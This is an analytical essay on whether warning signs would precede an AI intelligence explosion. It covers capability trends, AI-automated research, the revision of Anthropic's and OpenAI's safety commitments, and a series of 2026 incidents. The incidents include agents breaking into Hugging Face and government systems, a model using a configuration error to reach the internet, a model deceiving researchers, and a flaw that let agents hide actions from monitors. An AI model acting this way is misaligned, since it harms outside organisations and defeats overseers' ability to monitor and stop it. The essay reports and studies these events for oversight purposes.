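Such mistakes can be large. AI systems usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing anything out. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that systems could pass seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out in September 2026. A government that had timed its preparations to the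 forecast would have been years late.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of dozens of tests in its Capabilities Index to avoid relying on one set of tasks. The index gives every test a difficulty and every AI system a capability. Epoch assumes that a system's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the difficulty of the test, and finds the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link the tests.

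GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at almost the same pace, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

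A developer would find this index hard to manipulate because it would have to train its models for dozens of tests at once. But the points have no meaning outside the scale. A horizon of 160 hours at least describes the length of a task, whereas nobody knows what score, if any, would indicate that a system could run a research programme. The index is therefore better for showing whether the speed of progress has changed than for estimating how much progress remains.

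### How much AI research AI does

Good's mechanism starts when machines can design better machines, so the share of AI research that AI systems perform is the most direct sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which sorts tasks into six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains the two levels that matter most at present. AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction. At the next level, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI led rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent.

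Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings. If a new model rates more generously than the old one, the index will rise even if nothing else has changed.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's research staff were then using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for each day of their own, and by November they were using 5.7.

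OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its systems completed on their own rose from 23 per cent to 46 per cent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates vary widely by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learn what a system is good at and give it more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the system hasn't improved.

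Even an accurate measure of the share of research work done by AI can mislead. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI system that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick most of the apples but none of those at the top. AI could similarly do most of the tasks in a laboratory while people make nearly all the discoveries that advance the field. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, although one who worked on the early stage of training said that an AI system had suggested important ideas.

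An increase in the share of work that AI does also speeds up a project more when the share is already high. Suppose a project consists of 100 equal, sequential steps, and AI does some of them instantly. With 26 steps automated, the project runs 1.35 times as fast. With 90 it runs ten times as fast, and with 99, a hundred times. The rise from 90 to 99 per cent makes the work ten times faster, yet on a graph it would look much smaller than the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, which saves only about a quarter of the time.

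Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments pay less attention to how much code AI writes, which has almost reached its maximum, and more to which decisions people still make. They want companies to report whether AI systems choose the research questions, how much computing power the systems can use without permission, and which approvals only people can give.

### How much time a warning would leave

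Suppose officials treat a 16-hour horizon on METR's measure as the warning, and the last useful moment to act is when AI systems can do half of the tasks that take a person a 160-hour working month. Officials would then have as long as the horizon takes to grow tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings (log₂10). If the last useful moment is instead when the horizon reaches three months of work, they would have about 4.9 doublings.

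| Doubling time | Basis | From 16 hours to one month's work | From 16 hours to three months' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | Anthropic's estimate | 13 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 23 months | 34 months |

The four-month estimate comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Only part of this time is available for action. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart in May, which leaves 8, 11 or 21 months before the one-month threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law for advanced models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A law on the same timetable, even if it was signed the day METR published, would take effect in time only at the slowest of the three rates. A law already in force that specified what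 companies must do once a model reached 16 hours would be in time at all three.

None of these dates is a forecast of a Singularity. A system that completes half of all month-long software tasks would be doing work that many people can already do. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, the system would finish it without retrying any about once in a thousand attempts. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can usually check, while deciding what is worth building does not. The threshold is also a guess. Superhuman ability might arrive before AI systems can do a month's work reliably, long afterwards, or never.

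### Whether progress is speeding up

All three rates depend on a constant doubling time, which an intelligence explosion would shorten. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the best evidence that something like this has begun. Its estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and The Indian Express reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

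Other evidence points to a smaller change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models can argue for one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The stronger case for acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about a sixth higher than Epoch's 14. The two figures cover different periods and may not be strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that OpenAI's pace has doubled.

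In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven colleagues look for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Evidence available in July 2026 suggested that AI had not reached that point, though newer systems were probably approaching it. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several things that might end an acceleration early, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. METR did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

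Reports from staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a survey of its employees showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and people answer such questions poorly. METR's November assessment uses informal polls with some of the same faults, and the 12-fold gain in productivity that employees reported there is far larger than the speed-up in the company's models. The two figures are still compatible if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, since

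1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9.

The evidence for an acceleration is therefore much better at Anthropic than across the industry. But METR published its comparison of progress before and after October 2025 in November 2026, so the public learned of the change about a year after it may have begun. At the faster doubling times in the table, a warning that late would leave little or no time before the one-month threshold.

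### Who would see the signs

Part of that delay is unavoidable, because measuring progress takes time. But companies also decide what outsiders may know. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

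Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR, gave a serious reason for withholding the details of what drives the acceleration. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argues that publishing them would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, a full public warning could speed up the acceleration. Confidential reports to a government would avoid most of that danger, but they would help only if the officials who received them could act.

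People inside the companies see only a small part of what their AI systems do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that staff examine about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewing an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years. Anthropic could presumably work faster in an emergency, but outsiders don't know how much faster.

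OpenAI has described a case where monitoring worked fairly well. Its system flagged an AI agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The whole response took less than three hours, which would be quick even in a 100-hour takeoff. But this was a single run, and the people watching it could stop it without the agreement of a rival company or a legislature.

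Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test this kind of response regularly by planting faults in AI-written work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to the screens of staff who check luggage. Such a test measures whether someone would notice a sign, which a chart of AI capabilities cannot show. Reviewers who suspect a test may be unusually careful, so the results would probably overstate how many faults they normally catch.

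### Whether a hard takeoff would have precursors

Measurable signs can give warning only if they appear before a takeoff. Vinge expected a hard takeoff to come without obvious precursors, and whether he was right depends on what causes the takeoff.

If feedback causes a singularity, signs should appear first. The most detailed recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Greaves, who wrote about cluelessness. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately but needs a factory to make a better chip.

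The central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, progress speeds up while *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the margins of error are wide and extend below 1 in two of the three areas.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with *r* at about 1.4, in which each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. An observer who waited for all three doublings before raising the alarm would do so after ten and a half months, less than seven months before progress became ten times faster. That would still give warning, and the observer could have started preparing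 earlier, when AI took over the research.

Several things could slow or stop this process. By one estimate, software alone cannot cause an explosion if useful experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would help determine how strong the feedback is. They admit it is hard to define exactly when an explosion has begun.

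The time between generations of AI may be an especially good indicator. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot approach infinity in finite time unless the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Chalmers's example of generations that take two years, one year and then six months has this property. If every generation took three months, progress could still be very fast, but 100 hours would be too short for even one generation. For repeated improvement to produce a hard takeoff, the interval would first have to shrink from months to days, and the company's staff could hardly miss that.

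The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026. That is a short interval by past standards, but it does not show that each model built the next.

A hard takeoff could also come from one large leap, as in Vinge's story of an experiment that finally works. AI Impacts looked for similar leaps in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each trend, researchers calculated how many years it would have taken to reach a new record at the old rate of progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention added 150 units at once, they would call it a 150-year discontinuity.

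AI Impacts found ten events that clearly added more than 100 years of progress and five that clearly added between ten and 100. Its best guess was that another 48 also departed from the trend by at least ten years, but these were less certain. These counts do not show how common leaps are, because the project deliberately looked for technologies likely to contain them (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies, found 12 with leaps that looked big, and guessed that about four of these would survive closer study. That is 8 per cent of the 50, which the paper says might still be too high.

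Large leaps are uncommon but real, and extrapolating a trend would not have predicted them, though other evidence sometimes gave warning. One of Grace's ten cases is the nuclear bomb. A graph of explosive power would have shown nothing unusual in 1944, but physicists had by then known about fission for more than five years. Another is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, which stood half-built beside the Thames for years in public view.

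The closest match to Vinge's experiment is the discovery in early 1987 of a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at about 93 degrees above absolute zero, a much higher temperature than any earlier material. Even in that case, specialists had some notice, because two physicists in Zurich had found a related material the year before that worked at about 35 degrees. Vinge's researchers might get a similar hint from an experiment that almost succeeds, but only they would know about it, and they would have to decide whether to run the next one.

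## Whether commitments made in advance were kept

People who see a warning may have strong reasons to ignore it, especially if a rival is close behind them. One remedy is to decide in advance how to respond. Since 2023, leading AI developers have published policies that do this, and by 2026 their models had met some of the conditions in those policies.

### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes an approach that he had helped to develop the year before. A developer promises that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. If they are not ready, it will delay releasing the model, or stop developing it. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons:

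1. The developer defines the capability that triggers the promise, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this case, the model could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. Testers look for signs of that capability. They cannot ask novices to build a real weapon, so they mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to be a good adviser.
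3. If a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds the advice from a determined user. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.
4. A developer that cannot do both must not release the model or even keep it. It would probably have to pause development as its models came close to the tripwire.

Since the tests are imprecise, a developer can leave a margin for error by acting when a model seems near the tripwire. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can also accept the same promise, because those who expect it soon will expect the promise to lead to real precautions, while those who think it will never arrive will expect the promise to require only some tests.

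The promise can save time in an emergency. Suppose a company without a plan needs 10 days to agree that a model is dangerous, 20 days to agree on a response and 5 days to carry it out. A clear condition with a stated response could remove most of the first 30 days, but it wouldn't shorten the last 5 unless the company had also built the protections beforehand. Karnofsky expected the promise to help with that too, because a company that forecasts when its models will reach the tripwire can work out when each protection must be ready.

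A company can usually change its own promises, which weakens them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policies among the features such policies share. Some updating is unavoidable, because nobody in 2023 could describe the models of 2026 accurately, but the same procedures let a company drop a promise once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky hoped that regulators might eventually enforce commitments that companies had first tried out voluntarily.

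### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out a series of AI safety levels that required stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the levels of precaution that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

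The policy had some effect. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the third level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The if-then commitment worked as intended, and Anthropic acted on it before establishing that the protections were needed. This did not test the promise to pause, because the protections were ready in time.

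On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that promise (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, including the February report that METR reviewed.

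Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. To illustrate the competition argument, suppose two equally advanced companies each run a 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent. If one company stops for good, the risk falls to 5 per cent. But if its rival then becomes careless and runs a 10 per cent risk, stopping has slightly increased the overall risk.

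In this example, stopping backfires only if it doubles the rival's risk. That is conceivable if the careful company gives up the lead for years, but much less so if it pauses for two weeks to repair a fault. The old promise covered both kinds of pause, so competition was a better reason to narrow it than to drop it.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did before sailing past the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them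 like this and that he should hold the company to it.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

Karnofsky is probably right by the letter of the policy. But a promise to pause unless rivals carry on is much weaker than a promise to pause, and the staff seem to have described the stronger one. Competition was also foreseeable. Vinge had argued in 1993 that it would defeat this sort of restraint, and Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it wrote the policy. Nobody will find out whether the company would have kept its promise, because it withdrew the promise without ever announcing a pause under it.

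### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's promise to restrict development of dangerous models lasted until a model met the promise's condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document" and sorted dangerous capabilities into four levels. As Karnofsky summarises it, OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if, with safeguards in place, the model scored "high" or below. The top level was "critical".

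The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. In computer security, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

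The 2025 framework did not define that standard. In it, OpenAI stated that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. A critic complained at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards rarely specified how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in computer security. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also tightened its security controls, monitored all use of Astra as an agent and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

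On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the revision came after Astra neared the threshold, although OpenAI had expected in the 2025 text to update it before any model got there. OpenAI had enough time to write the Critical standard in the six months after its first High rating, when Critical was plainly the next level to prepare for.

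OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. In it, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it released Astra within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned users these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security abilities at first.

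Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads the word "halt". On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had a written Critical standard, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. On a looser reading, those controls were the standard, and work that met them could go on. The looser reading fits the wording, under which OpenAI only had to specify the safeguards before it resumed. But on that reading, the company wrote the standard after the model existed, under pressure to release it, and then judged its own compliance. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders on such decisions, the leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

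The framework still seems to have done some good. OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, used a definition it had written 16 months earlier and held back parts of a valuable product. It also reported that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

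The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it released Astra. A company that wants to be free to respond to rivals could write such conditions into its promise from the start, so that outsiders would know when the promise might no longer bind it.

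### What the companies did after incidents

Most of the pauses in the summer of 2026 followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a computer-security test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted from the 11th to the 13th, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on the 16th. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

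OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. A more limited and secure way to run code became available fairly quickly, but staff had to check each kind of work separately before it could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

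In the 2025 framework, OpenAI did not commit to any of this after an incident. It committed only to check any evidence that its safeguards were not working and to review those safeguards. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, so the framework may have contributed to the longer delays. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, which is a substantial increase for a company in a race.

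Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This partial pause came six months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Competition evidently did not prevent a short, partial pause, though it might have prevented a longer one.

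Another incident came to light much more slowly. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending gained access to an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, and then to three more government systems. The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual people's claims. OpenAI told the Australian government almost three months later, and the authorities criticised the delay.

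Those three months include both the time before OpenAI noticed the access and the time it then took to tell anyone. OpenAI began reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face attack. If it found the access through that review, it had been unaware of it for at least a month. Better monitoring would help OpenAI notice sooner, and a reporting deadline would shorten the wait after that. By late October, the review had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

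In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged the run quickly, but staff took hours to stop it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system meant to stop it automatically had failed. OpenAI paused training and most internal use of its most capable models, then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

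OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model had ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers during internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said more mildly that the model fell short on keeping to its task, getting permission and telling users what it had done.

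A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date because it did well on much the same qualities. In tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and the original Astra never had. Good results for one version evidently did not reliably predict results for the next. But OpenAI found the fault before release and accepted the commercial cost of acting on it.

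| Action | Written plan or improvised | Prompted by | How quickly | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops risky use of its best models in research clusters | Improvised | July incident | Immediately, once it knew; the attack had begun nine days earlier | Lifted in stages over several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Improvised | Mainly the July incident | Within weeks | Two weeks |
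| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Mostly improvised | July incident and Astra's possible rating | Within weeks | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that fails its new security requirements | Plan, with details improvised | Threshold | Within a day | Varied; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced security abilities | Plan | Threshold | Before release | Gradual expansion after release |
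| Anthropic pauses riskier training and external security tests | Apparently improvised | Incidents | Months after the earliest incident | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and most internal use of its best models | Improvised | September incident | Same day, by its own count | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly planned | Internal tests | Before release | Never released; a successor came about seven weeks later |

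According to the table, the written plans account for only part of what the companies did. The plans worked best for a danger that somebody had already defined. Nobody had written down what to do if agents escaped during a test, perhaps because the policies mostly covered what a model could do rather than what it had done.

Incidents also persuade people in a way that test scores cannot, because a company can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold but not whether another company's systems have been broken into. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that such disputes are a reason to distrust present judgement. If people had written conditions for a pause in 2020, they might have included an AI system that appeared to deceive its makers, and models have since met or nearly met such conditions. The paper concludes that developers should act as if they had made those commitments.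 This is a useful check on whether standards have slipped, but it is weaker as a rule, because someone who writes the conditions afterwards can choose ones that have already been met.

None of the pauses was long enough to slow AI progress much. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, METR's time horizon would be only about 18 per cent shorter, assuming that it doubles every 89 days. The pauses gave the company time to repair its security but were too short for governments to pass a law.

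### Calls to slow down together

Judging by Anthropic's complaint about competition, companies would find it easier to pause together. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had the same theme. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, co-ordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking co-operation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

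Letting in outside evaluators was the easiest proposal to adopt, since a company can do it without waiting for anyone else. It does not solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause, but it could help indirectly, because companies are more likely to accept a joint limit if outsiders can check that everyone is keeping to it.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but these terms do not specify a capability at which a company must stop, so the accord does little to replace the promise Anthropic had withdrawn.

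### What has happened since October

OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after it restarted. This delay was twice as long as the pause itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

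OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the shelved model, on 17 November. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and described the two companies as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. Calls for a slower pace had not ended the race, though they may have made it easier for a company to admit to a delay.

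The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented pausing training and holding back models as now part of the company's normal practice. Each model must pass a safety review before internal use and another before release. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are written arguments that an activity is safe enough, and trains its leading models without live internet access. These rules make planned policy of some measures that were improvised over the summer. But OpenAI says it will pause when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which leaves more to its own judgement than a promise to pause when a model reaches a stated capability.

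### How fast people could act

These events happened slowly enough for people to learn from them. After the July attack, OpenAI's staff spent weeks deciding which work could safely resume. After the September incident, the company paused most work with its best models the same day. In November it introduced Control Room, which can halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A soft takeoff would allow more of this learning, provided that the early incidents were small enough to survive.

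A takeoff lasting under 100 hours would have been over before several of these responses began. Nine days, or 216 hours, passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. The Australian government learned of the June access almost three months later. The 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its confirmed rating is a short time for a company to assess a new product, but it is six times as long as a 100-hour takeoff.

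Control Room is the preparation that comes closest to working at that speed, because nobody has to negotiate during the emergency. If the system fails, it automatically rejects every request to run a model, which is the safe response. But the 35 seconds start only when a monitor or a person decides to stop the work, and a machine that could hide its actions from the monitors, as the weakness found by METR and Redwood might have allowed, would never prompt that decision.
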